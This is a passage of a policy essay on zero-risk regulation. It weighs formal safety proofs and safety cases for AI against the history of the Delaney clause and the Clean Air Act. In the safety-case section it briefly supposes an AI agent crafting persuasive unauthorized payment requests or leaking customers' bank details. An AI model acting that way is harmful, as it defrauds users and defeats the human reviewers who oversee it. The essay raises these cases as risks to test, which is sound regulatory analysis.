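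Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a proof of safety. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe over n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality. Suppose the plant's AI acts once a second and ε is one in a million. After a day, or 86,400 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92 percent. After a week it is about 55 percent. The plant may be much safer than that, but the proof can't guarantee it, even if the risk inside the model is exactly zero.

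### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson makes five objections to this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Three are about the world model: proofs apply to symbols, not physical things; the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model; and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They did not prove that the landing itself would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50 percent chance of failure to only about 40 percent.

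Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. An engineer who can't predict a temperature may still know that it will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be enough for the proof. Similarly, software could compare a virus's proteins with those on the surface of a human cell to check whether any would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

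This answers the claim that a proof needs a full simulation, but it also narrows what the proof establishes. Dickson notes that DNA could do harm if someone used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert it directly into human cells. Such a sequence might pass a check for viral entry. A zero-risk standard would require proof that the DNA can't hurt anyone, which is a much stronger claim than that a virus can't get into cells.

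Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the system they are using is the one the proof covers. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is running. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, backed by special hardware, to tie each proof to its system. That could work, though someone would still have to make sure that the hardware is sound.

The two sides disagree less about zero risk than their argument suggests. Dickson accuses people who advocate safety proofs of promising a 0 percent failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies in a comment on the post that the approach doesn't rely on that and that a specification can include probabilities of harm. Ammann adds that the approach isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. It suits power grids and supply chains better. A law requiring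 developers to prove a chatbot harmless would thus demand more than leading advocates of proof think they can deliver.

### What cheap proofs change

Dickson's remaining objection was that AI would probably help with proving theorems but would not help much with modeling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late.

AI can now help prove theorems. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems."

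In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software placed a very high burden of labor on experts. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that coding agents could make it practical to verify many parts of the infrastructure around AI systems.

Making proofs easier to produce helps less with specifying what a system should do. A compression library is easy to specify, since decompressing a compressed file must return the original, but nobody has an equally clear definition of harmless advice.

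Even in mathematics, someone has to check that a proof is about the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, recommends tests for AI-generated code before anyone relies on it. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A regulator who accepted a checked proof about an AI system without reading the theorem could also be wrong about what had been proved, with worse consequences.

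Some researchers are trying to certify narrower properties of chatbots. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented ways to certify properties such as secure code generation, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks provide. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for working on AI safety.

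The UK's main public investment in this idea has moved toward software too. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

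In 2025 ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning part of the work (ARIA 2025), then canceled the competition that autumn. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money into verification tools instead. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

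Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann also predicts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. This is close to Dickson's point about where the difficulty lies.

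ARIA turned to a field where proofs have a good record, rather than concluding that they don't work. In an earlier US defence programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, but legislators shouldn't count on it to produce a proof of safety for general-purpose AI.

### Undecidability

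Some people argue that proving AI safe is impossible in principle. Haider claims in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of highly advanced AI is unattainable, partly because of limits on what computers can compute. The best-known limit is undecidability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever cause harm, such as launching a missile. A program could run a harmless calculation and launch a missile when the calculation finishes. To be right about every such program, a checker would have to determine whether any given calculation ever finishes, and Turing showed that no general method can do this.

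This rules out a checker that works on every program, but a developer can still prove that a particular program is safe, or choose a design that makes the proof easier, for example by limiting how long the program runs and which commands it can issue. A regulator can also refuse any program that the checker can't classify as safe or unsafe.

Other impossibility results also depend on strict definitions. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan show that a system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at once if "accurate" means never making a false claim and "human-level" means always matching human ability. The result doesn't apply to a system that sometimes declines to answer questions people can answer. For chatbots, the lack of a definition of harm is a more immediate obstacle than any of these theorems.

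### What a regulator could ask for instead

A regulator can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It can also require the developer to state its confidence in the conclusion.

Suppose a developer claims that its agent will make an unauthorized payment in fewer than one in a million tasks. Testing that directly would take 3 million clean tasks. The developer could instead require a person to approve every payment, and argue as follows:

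- A formal proof shows that the payment software rejects any payment without approval.
- In 3,000 test tasks, the agent never requested an unauthorized payment, so it does so in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks.
- Testers sent the human reviewers 3,000 unauthorized requests, and the reviewers rejected them all, so they approve fewer than one in 1,000.

Multiplying the two rates gives less than one in a million, after only 6,000 tests. The developer has 95 percent confidence in each rate, so it can claim at least 90 percent confidence that both hold. Raising the confidence in each rate to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more tests.

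The regulator can then challenge the weakest step. The agent might write more persuasive requests than the testers did, or the reviewers might get careless after months of approving legitimate payments. Either could make the real risk far higher than one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that the failure rates of backup components can be multiplied only if the components fail independently.

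*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal proof as one type of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgment, and stresses that the verified model must match the system the developer built. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. All five combine firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

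Touzet and colleagues also warn that a safety case does not replace mapping the ways a system could cause harm. The payment argument, for instance, does not cover the possibility that the agent leaks customers' bank details. When data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating risks in broad bands, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, because a precise figure would be misleading.

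*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, discusses acceptable risk, independent verification and pre-release safety evidence under the heading of gaps. Safety cases could help with the evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A regulator could also require each safety case to state what would invalidate it. The payment developer could add fake unauthorized requests to the reviewers' queue every week, and suspend the agent if the reviewers approved one. For systems with proofs, Ammann recommends software that compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode when the two diverge.

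## The Delaney clause, a zero-risk rule for food

The Delaney clause bars US regulators from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congress enacted it in 1958, and officials have since enforced it, worked around it and tried to reinterpret it. Congress exempted pesticides in 1996, but the clause still applies to other additives and to food colors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it again in November 2026.

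### How the clause works

A company that wants to put a new additive in food generally has to show a "reasonable certainty" that the additive will do no harm when used as intended. This standard is demanding, but it lets the FDA consider the dose. A preservative that damages rats' livers in large amounts can pass if people will eat far less of it.

Under the Delaney clause, the FDA can't approve any amount of an additive once it finds that the additive induces cancer in an appropriate test. JD Supra's *The Changing Landscape of U.S. Food Additive Regulation* calls the clause a "categorical, hazard-based override" of the ordinary standard. The ordinary standard depends on how likely harm is at the amounts people eat, whereas the clause depends on whether a substance can cause cancer. FDA scientists have discretion only in judging whether a test was sound and whether the additive caused the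 tumors.

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, proposed the clause partly because the FDA had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney said the Aramite decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked," according to *Les v. Reilly*, a 1992 decision on the clause by the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. In 1960 Congress put a nearly identical clause into the law on color additives.

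Zero-risk bias may have helped the clause pass, but supporters also had a scientific argument. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the FDA, testified in 1960 that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. If that was true, officials had no basis for choosing any limit above zero. Flemming promised to ask Congress for more discretion once scientists could set safe levels, because he thought elected representatives should make that decision. Another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, relied on this testimony in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

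The clause requires less of companies than the phrase "zero-risk rule" suggests. They have to test an additive, but the clause doesn't apply if the tests find no cancer, so they don't have to prove that the risk is zero. If 50 rats eat an additive and none develops a tumor, the true tumor rate at that dose could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three. Partly for this reason, toxicologists give the animals very large doses, so that even a weak carcinogen will produce enough tumors to notice.

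A similar AI rule would ban any model that gave a tester working instructions for a nerve agent, regardless of how likely a real user would be to succeed. A developer whose model passed the test would not have to prove that nobody could misuse it. Regulators could apply this rule much more easily than one that required proof of no risk, though it would let through dangers that the test missed.

### How better science widened the clause's reach

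A cosmetics trade group told the D.C. Circuit that when Congress passed the clause, scientists knew of only four substances that caused cancer in people. By 1978, the group said, they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that caused cancer in animals. The group included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein in its list of animal carcinogens, and warned that a literal reading of the clause could deprive Americans of a healthy diet.

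The court considered this exaggerated. Congress had known in 1960 that some common foods were suspected carcinogens, and the legal definition of a food additive excludes substances that experts generally recognize as safe. But the court admitted it wasn't clear how that exception fits with an absolute ban on carcinogens.

Chemists also learned to detect much smaller residues, and the Delaney clause bans even a trace of a carcinogenic additive. Better measurements revealed more pesticides that become concentrated when manufacturers process a crop, for example by drying grapes into raisins, which brought those pesticides under the clause.

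Older products had an advantage, because many had passed only crude tests. *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (Bauer, 1997) explains that the clause could block a new pesticide with a very small known risk while farmers went on using an older one with a larger risk that nobody had measured. A similar rule for AI could have the same effect, because the developer that tested its model most thoroughly would be the most likely to find a failure that got the model banned.

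### Ways around the clause

Congress made the first exception in 1962. Cattle farmers were using DES, a synthetic hormone that makes animals grow faster and can cause cancer. Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed as long as approved test methods found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. The FDA eventually required test methods sensitive enough to detect an amount posing a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, so in practice "no residue" came to mean a residue below a risk threshold. The FDA still banned DES in 1979, after better tests found it in beef liver.

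The FDA made another exception, for impurities. The dye Green No. 5 contained a tiny amount of a chemical that caused cancer in animals, but the dye itself did not in tests. The FDA reasoned that the clause applied to the additive as a whole, not to each constituent, and a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Scott v. FDA* (1984). The distinction fits the clause's wording better than its purpose. As the D.C. Circuit later pointed out, if a carcinogen has no safe dose, anything that contains it should be carcinogenic too.

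The most famous exception was for saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it after Canadian researchers found bladder tumors in rats that had eaten very large amounts. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, another sweetener, in 1969, so a saccharin ban would have left Americans without an artificial sweetener. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and before the end of the year Congress put a moratorium on the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress renewed the moratorium repeatedly and dropped the label in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumors came from a process in rats that doesn't occur in people. That evidence wasn't available in 1977, when Congress suspended its own rule because the public wanted saccharin.

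Food and cosmetic dyes already in use in 1960 could stay on the market for two and a half years while companies tested them. The FDA could extend that deadline, and it did so for decades. In 1987 three of these dyes, including Red No. 3, still had provisional approval for some uses. Makers of Red No. 3 kept selling it for food until the 2020s.

For most of its first three decades, the clause was strict for new additives and much looser for products that people already used. Congress openly abandoned part of the clause when it made exceptions for animal drugs and saccharin, while the FDA reinterpreted the clause in its treatment of impurities.

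### Two dyes and the de minimis exception

In 1986 the FDA claimed a general power to ignore very small cancer risks. It approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and argued that the law contained an implied exception for de minimis risks, which it put at anything below one in a million.

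The difference between the two risks is clearer across a whole population. If all 240 million Americans had used both dyes at the worst-case level, the orange dye would have caused about 0.013 cancers over their lifetimes, so most likely none, and the red dye about 27. Even 27 is very small next to the 250,000 cancer deaths a year that alarmed Congress in 1960.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the legal limit of a natural mold toxin every 250 days would give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, which was nine times the risk from the riskier dye.

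The court also worried that a literal reading could make people less safe. A cosmetics company that couldn't use a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. The second dye would be twice as dangerous but could be legal, because the clause covers only cancer.

Even so, the court ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance." The same section of the law required the FDA to weigh factors such as exposure for every other hazard, but a dye found to induce cancer "shall not be listed." Scientists had also proposed almost exactly the exception the FDA now wanted to a House committee, which rejected it as a weakening of the clause.

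As a fallback, the FDA argued that a dye posing only a trivial risk to people does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this too, because it would have let the FDA use its estimate of human risk to override a finding that a dye causes cancer in animals.

The judges could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule for dyes. The public was frightened of cancer, and legislators thought color additives had little value. One said people could do without some shades of lipstick if nobody could make them safely. Congress could change the rule if it turned out badly.

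The same court had recently held that the phrase "ample margin of safety" in the Clean Air Act didn't require a risk-free environment. The Delaney clause's wording, "found to induce cancer in man or animal", left the FDA much less discretion once it had made that finding.

### What zero risk would have done to pesticides

Pesticides caused a bigger problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a legal maximum, called a tolerance, for each pesticide residue on each food. For raw food, the law let the EPA weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits to the food supply. But if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the residue counted as a food additive and fell under the Delaney clause. The EPA would then refuse a tolerance for the raw crop as well, because farmers often don't know whether their tomatoes will be sold fresh or made into paste.

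In 1985 the EPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the clause's effects. The council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) estimated the dietary cancer risk from 28 of the 53 pesticides that the EPA suspected of causing tumors, then compared four possible rules. Bauer reports that the second rule would have revoked 51 percent of tolerances, a figure that appears in the full study but not in its summary.

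| Rule | Cut in estimated cancer risk | Tolerances revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk for all food | 100% | 100% |
| Zero risk for processed food and the crops it comes from | 55% | 51% |
| One-in-a-million limit for all food | 98% | 32% |
| One-in-a-million limit for processed food, also revoking tolerances on the parent crop | 35% | Fewest of the four |

The second rule is close to a strict reading of the Delaney clause. The third would have removed far more risk while banning fewer pesticide uses, and this comparison became one of the best-known arguments against the clause.

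The comparison between the two rules is easy to misread because they differ in which foods they cover as well as in their risk threshold. About 45 percent of the estimated risk came from foods that the EPA considered to have no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables. The rule limited to processed food did not cover any of them. When two rules cover the same foods, a zero-risk rule removes more of the estimated risk than a one-in-a-million limit does. For all food, the reductions are 100 percent and 98 percent, and for processed food alone they are 55 percent and 35 percent.

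The gap between 55 and 98 percent is mainly evidence against leaving raw foods out. Comparing the two rules that cover all food gives the better argument against zero. Tightening the limit from one in a million to zero would have removed the last 2 percent of the estimated risk, but farmers would have lost the remaining 68 percent of tolerances. Nearly 80 percent of the total estimated risk came from 10 pesticides on 15 foods, so a regulator could remove much of it by restricting the worst uses first.

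The National Research Council acknowledged that extending the clause to raw food would have eliminated the risk from these pesticides, and a supporter of zero risk could argue that Congress should have done so. But the Council expected severe disruption for some crops and regions, particularly in controlling plant diseases. Such disruption makes it harder to persuade a legislature to apply a rule more widely.

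### Why banning one fungicide could raise the risk

Fungicides accounted for about 60 percent of the estimated risk but less than 10 percent, by weight, of the pesticides farmers applied. Nine suspected carcinogens made up about 90 percent of fungicide sales. These nine posed comparable risks, and farmers could often use one in place of another.

Suppose apple growers can use either of two fungicides. Fungicide A poses a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in a million to people who eat the apples, and fungicide B poses a risk of 5 in a million. The EPA finishes its review of A first and bans it. Growers switch to B, which more than doubles the risk to people who had been eating apples treated with A. The risk stays at that level until the EPA bans B too. The National Research Council found that banning fungicides one at a time could increase the total risk in some cases, and in many others would reduce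 it only slightly.

A one-in-a-million limit would not solve this by itself, because an agency could still ban A before it reviewed B. The National Research Council therefore recommended reviewing all the pesticides on a crop together. It estimated that lowering tolerances across whole crops could cut the risk from fungicides by up to half with only minor adjustments for farmers.

The Delaney clause also made substitution worse by keeping out new products. If a chemical company invented fungicide C, with a risk of 1 in 10 million, the EPA could not approve it for a crop whose processing concentrated the residue, even though it would have replaced A and B. The EPA had refused tolerances for weak carcinogens, but it had not yet used the clause to revoke any existing tolerance, usually because it lacked good enough data. Some pesticides in use carried estimated risks as high as 1 in 10,000,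 and about 90 percent of the total estimated risk came from tolerances granted before 1978.

This record is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's statement that officials had enforced the clause "strictly and literally" from 1958 until the late 1980s. They had done so for new pesticides, but for old ones the clause was close to symbolic. The National Research Council counted 31 processed foods with approved tolerances that appeared to conflict with the clause, and another 778 for which suspected carcinogens were registered but no processed-food tolerance existed.

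The risk figures are imprecise. The study assumed every residue was at its legal maximum, though actual residues may differ. It used the EPA's estimates of how strongly each chemical causes cancer, which had not been formally peer reviewed and could be off by orders of magnitude. It also left out 25 of the 53 pesticides suspected of causing cancer.

Other assumptions affected the comparison between the rules. The 55 percent figure came from counting every residue in processed food as illegal, but the clause covered only residues that became concentrated, so its real effect would have been smaller. The 98 percent figure depended on the EPA never making an exception for a useful pesticide, which was unlikely. The National Research Council told readers to focus on general patterns rather than specific numbers, and it expected a consistent one-in-a-million limit to do better than the clause even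 after allowing for these problems.

It still endorsed zero as a long-term goal, calling the elimination of carcinogenic pesticides from food "an appropriate aspiration of regulation."

### The second court defeat and the 1996 reform

In October 1988 the EPA responded to the study by adopting its own de minimis exception. The exception would allow pesticides with a cancer risk below one in a million, and perhaps riskier ones if their benefits were large enough. On this basis the EPA kept its approvals for four pesticides it had just classified as carcinogens, including benomyl on raisins and tomato products.

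Opponents of the policy asked the EPA to revoke the approvals and sued when it refused. The EPA argued that the *Public Citizen* decision covered only colors and that Congress had never meant the clause to be so rigid for pesticides. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that Aramite, which had prompted the clause, was a pesticide. It also rejected the EPA's argument that an exception would be more sensible, holding that only Congress could make that change.

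The EPA now had to enforce the clause against products that farmers relied on. It said the ruling would affect about 35 pesticides, more than a tenth of those used on American food crops, and that the number would probably grow as it received more test results.

Congress still took four years to act. Few of the main players wanted to keep the zero-risk rule for pesticides. A 1989 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have replaced it with a risk limit of one in a million, and the Clinton administration proposed "a reasonable certainty of no harm" in 1993. According to Bauer, the disputes were largely about the details of the replacement, such as whether the EPA should consider a pesticide's economic benefits and whether states could set stricter limits. Eight congressional committees had a say, and legislators also felt pressure from voters who feared that any reform would endanger their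 health.

The Food Quality Protection Act then passed the House by 417 votes to 0 in July 1996, and the Senate approved it the next day without debate. Bauer suggests several reasons, including the threat of losing widely used pesticides after the court's decision, Republicans' wish for an environmental achievement before an election, and exhaustion. The court's strict reading probably helped end the zero-risk rule for pesticides, because Congress had much less reason to take a difficult vote while the EPA was ignoring small risks.

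The act left the clause in place but changed the definition of "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues. A single standard now applied to raw and processed food, requiring "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure outside work. The EPA could still consider benefits, but only within limits. For example, it could not allow more than twice the lifetime cancer risk it would otherwise permit.

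In some respects the new law was stricter than the old one. The EPA had to determine separately that each tolerance was safe for children, and for harms other than cancer it normally had to add a tenfold safety margin. It also had to review every existing tolerance within ten years. The review was important because most of the estimated risk came from old tolerances.

The same agency regulated the same hazard before and after the reform, which allows a rough comparison. By 1987 the EPA had not revoked any existing tolerance under the Delaney clause. By 2006 it had reviewed more than 9,600 old tolerances under the new law and recommended revoking about 3,200.

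The change from zero risk to "reasonable certainty" explains at most part of the revocations. Congress had also added a deadline and the protections for children, many of the revocations had nothing to do with cancer, and some covered uses that manufacturers had already given up. But the revocations do show that the EPA could still remove pesticides from food without a zero-risk rule. A clear duty to review old products may have mattered more than the exact threshold.

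### The clause since 1996

The Delaney clause still covers additives and colors, and since 1996 the FDA has mostly applied it in response to petitions from outside groups. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for six synthetic flavorings after environmental and consumer groups showed that they caused cancer in animals. The FDA said the flavorings posed no risk to public health at the levels people ate. The same chemicals remained legal where they occur naturally, as pulegone does in peppermint, because a natural component of a plant isn't an additive.

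Red No. 3 took much longer to ban. In 1990 the FDA banned it in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin because it caused tumors in rats, but companies could still put it in candy and pills. Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022, and in January 2025 it revoked the remaining approvals. Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Bans Use of Red No. 3 in Food and Ingested Drugs* reports that the FDA acted "as a matter of law." The agency said the dye caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in people. It gave makers of ingested drugs until January 2028 to reformulate, even though the law treats the dye as unsafe at any dose.

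In November 2026 the FDA revoked several approvals for solvents used with food colors. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026), only one revocation relied on the Delaney clause. It covered methylene chloride in inks for marking fruits and vegetables and followed a petition from the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups. The FDA revoked the other approvals, for making colors from annatto, paprika and turmeric, because industry no longer used the solvents for that purpose.

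The Delaney-based revocation may not have changed much either. According to an earlier FDA notice, the color manufacturers' trade association had also asked the agency to remove the ink approval. The FDA (2026) has been removing other outdated permissions, including one for the dye Orange B, which companies had abandoned.

Since 1996, the FDA has enforced the clause as written in the cases that petitioners brought to it. Between those cases, the clause has sometimes been little more than symbolic. For example, a dye that the FDA barred from lipstick as a carcinogen remained legal in food for another 35 years.

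The FDA can exempt traces that migrate from packaging into food, up to 1.5 micrograms per person per day, if they are not known or suspected carcinogens. Food Packaging Forum's *US government proposes mandatory GRAS notification, advances definition of ultra-processed foods* (2026) reports that the agency is considering extending this exemption to very small amounts of substances that companies add directly to food.

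The new limit would be 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, which is still 1.5 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kilograms. The proposal would allow carcinogenic impurities to pose a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million. This would set a numerical limit on the risk from impurities, over which *Scott* had already left the FDA some discretion. It would not create a de minimis exception for carcinogenic additives, which the courts have refused to allow. The FDA is taking comments on the proposal until December 9, 2026.

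### What defenders value in the clause

The simplest defense of the clause is moral. EDF argues that "no concentration of a carcinogen should be acceptable" in food and objects that FDA regulations allow some. This position is easiest to accept for something like a dye, which gives people very little in return for even a tiny risk, and harder to accept for a fungicide if the likely replacement is more dangerous.

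Defenders also value the clause's clarity. Bauer quotes the legal scholar William Rodgers, who praised it for avoiding the "compromised and ambiguous form" of most legislation. An official who finds that an additive causes cancer doesn't need to estimate how much of it people eat or what their risk is at that dose. In the dye case, the D.C. Circuit observed that the FDA's proposed exception would have taken more work than a ban because it required a risk assessment on top of the animal tests.

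The clause's clarity has limits, because people can still dispute whether a substance causes cancer at all. The National Research Council complained that the EPA had spent considerable resources on long scientific assessments of that question. Some defenders reply that the clause would work well if officials demanded strong evidence before calling something a carcinogen. That would avoid some needless bans but give officials back some of the discretion that Delaney wanted to remove.

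There was good reason to distrust that discretion. The FDA had knowingly allowed Aramite in food, and the EPA, when it could weigh benefits, tolerated pesticides with estimated risks of one in 10,000. An agency under pressure from industry can usually find some benefit that seems to justify a risk. A strict numerical limit would also constrain the agency, but a company could still try to get under it by disputing the exposure estimates.

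The clause is especially useful to campaign groups that want an additive banned. Under the "reasonable certainty" standard, they have to challenge the FDA's judgment about what dose is safe, and courts tend to defer to agencies on such questions. Under the Delaney clause, they can win by pointing to a sound study showing that the additive causes cancer in animals. Petitioners used the clause to force the FDA to ban Red No. 3, a dye it had left in food for decades, but by the FDA's account the ban prevented no human cancers.

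Finally, the clause pushes companies to reformulate. Candy makers have other ways to color their products red, and makers of ingested drugs have three years to find replacements. The National Research Council expected rigorous enforcement to turn pesticide research away from carcinogens. But it expected companies to spend less on developing chemical pesticides overall, and fungicides that don't damage genetic material were particularly hard to invent.

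The clause has lasted longest for additives that were easy to replace, such as dyes and synthetic flavorings, several of which the FDA has banned without much public protest. When the clause threatened the last artificial sweetener on the market, and later dozens of pesticides, Congress intervened. These are only a few cases, and the exception for impurities in Green No. 5 doesn't fit the pattern. But they suggest that an absolute AI rule would be more likely to survive if it covered a product people could easily replace, such as a talking toy, than if it covered a general-purpose model that millions used at work.

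## How strict pollution and workplace mandates produced few rules

The Delaney clause mostly worked by keeping products off the market. If regulators did nothing, a new food additive stayed illegal. By contrast, under Section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act, a similarly strict rule for toxic air pollution, factories could keep emitting a pollutant until the EPA set a limit for it. The agency set limits for only seven pollutants in twenty years.

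The law's strictness, which critics of absolute standards often blame for this record, probably did slow the EPA down. But it was not the only cause, and some equally strict parts of the same Act worked much better.

### How listing a pollutant could close an industry

Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, describes how section 112 worked:

1. The EPA decided whether to list a pollutant as hazardous, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to increase deaths or serious illness. For most pollutants, this decision had no deadline.
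2. Once it had listed a pollutant, the EPA had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 days to make them final.
3. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health."
4. New plants had to comply immediately and existing plants within 90 days, though the EPA could grant waivers of up to two years.

Once the EPA listed a pollutant, citizens could sue if it missed a deadline. The agency could avoid setting limits only by finding that the pollutant was "clearly" not hazardous, which Graham considers practically impossible to prove.

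Congress expected the section to cover a few very dangerous substances. A Senate report suggested asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium. But scientists then identified dozens of possible carcinogens in the air, and the EPA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was completely safe, so only zero emissions would protect everyone. In 1979 the EPA concluded that a zero limit for all such pollutants would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking and petroleum refining, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

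The EPA could avoid all this by not listing a pollutant, and its listing process became very slow. It had listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury promptly, without estimating the size of the risk. By the early 1980s it wanted a full health assessment first, which took one to two years to write and another three to six months for its scientific advisory board to review. In 1977 the EPA identified 37 priority candidates. By June 1983 it had started assessments for 19 of them, and the board had approved two in writing.

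Mendeloff reported in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* that by 1981 the EPA had regulated four pollutants (asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride) and listed three more. It had not finished a new standard since 1976. Goldstein and Carruth (2003) reported in *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States* that by 1990 it had listed eight and regulated seven. These rules covered only some sources of each pollutant.

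Congress originally wanted strict limits on only a few substances, so the low count is not quite as bad as it looks. By the 1980s, though, both environmental groups and industry wanted to change the law.

An AI law could create the same incentive if designating a model as dangerous automatically required the developer to eliminate all risk. A regulator that didn't want to shut down a popular model could keep studying it for years instead of designating it. Meanwhile, the developer would face no requirements, not even for cheap safeguards.

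### Almost three years to regulate vinyl chloride

The EPA took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, after scientists discovered that it causes cancer in people. Mendeloff cites David Doniger, an environmental lawyer who later argued the 1987 case against the EPA. Doniger thought the agency was reluctant either to ignore the literal meaning of section 112 or to close the industries involved. He wanted tighter limits on vinyl chloride, so his explanation is fairly strong evidence that strictness caused delay. But ordinary rulemaking would have taken some of that time however the law was worded.

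In 1976 the EPA compromised by requiring plants to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent. About 4.6 million people lived around the plants, and the EPA estimated that uncontrolled emissions would cause between less than one and 20 cancers among them for each year of exposure. A 95 percent cut would lower the upper estimate to one.

Preventing that last cancer would have meant closing the industry. The EPA considered the cost grossly disproportionate, and worried that some substitutes for vinyl chloride would be flammable or create new health risks. It had made a similar compromise on asbestos in 1973, when it restricted visible emissions instead of banning all emissions, even though it could not identify a safe level.

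The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the vinyl chloride standard, arguing that the law required the EPA to consider only health. In a settlement, the EPA agreed to propose tighter limits and adopt zero emissions as a goal. It published the proposal in 1977, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew it in 1985.

Section 112 was more than symbolic, since it changed practices at vinyl chloride plants. But the EPA had reinterpreted "ample margin of safety" to mean roughly the best control industry could feasibly achieve.

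### One strict rule or five moderate ones

Mendeloff argued in 1981 that regulators set limits that were too strict on the toxic substances they did regulate, and that this was partly why they left too many others unregulated.

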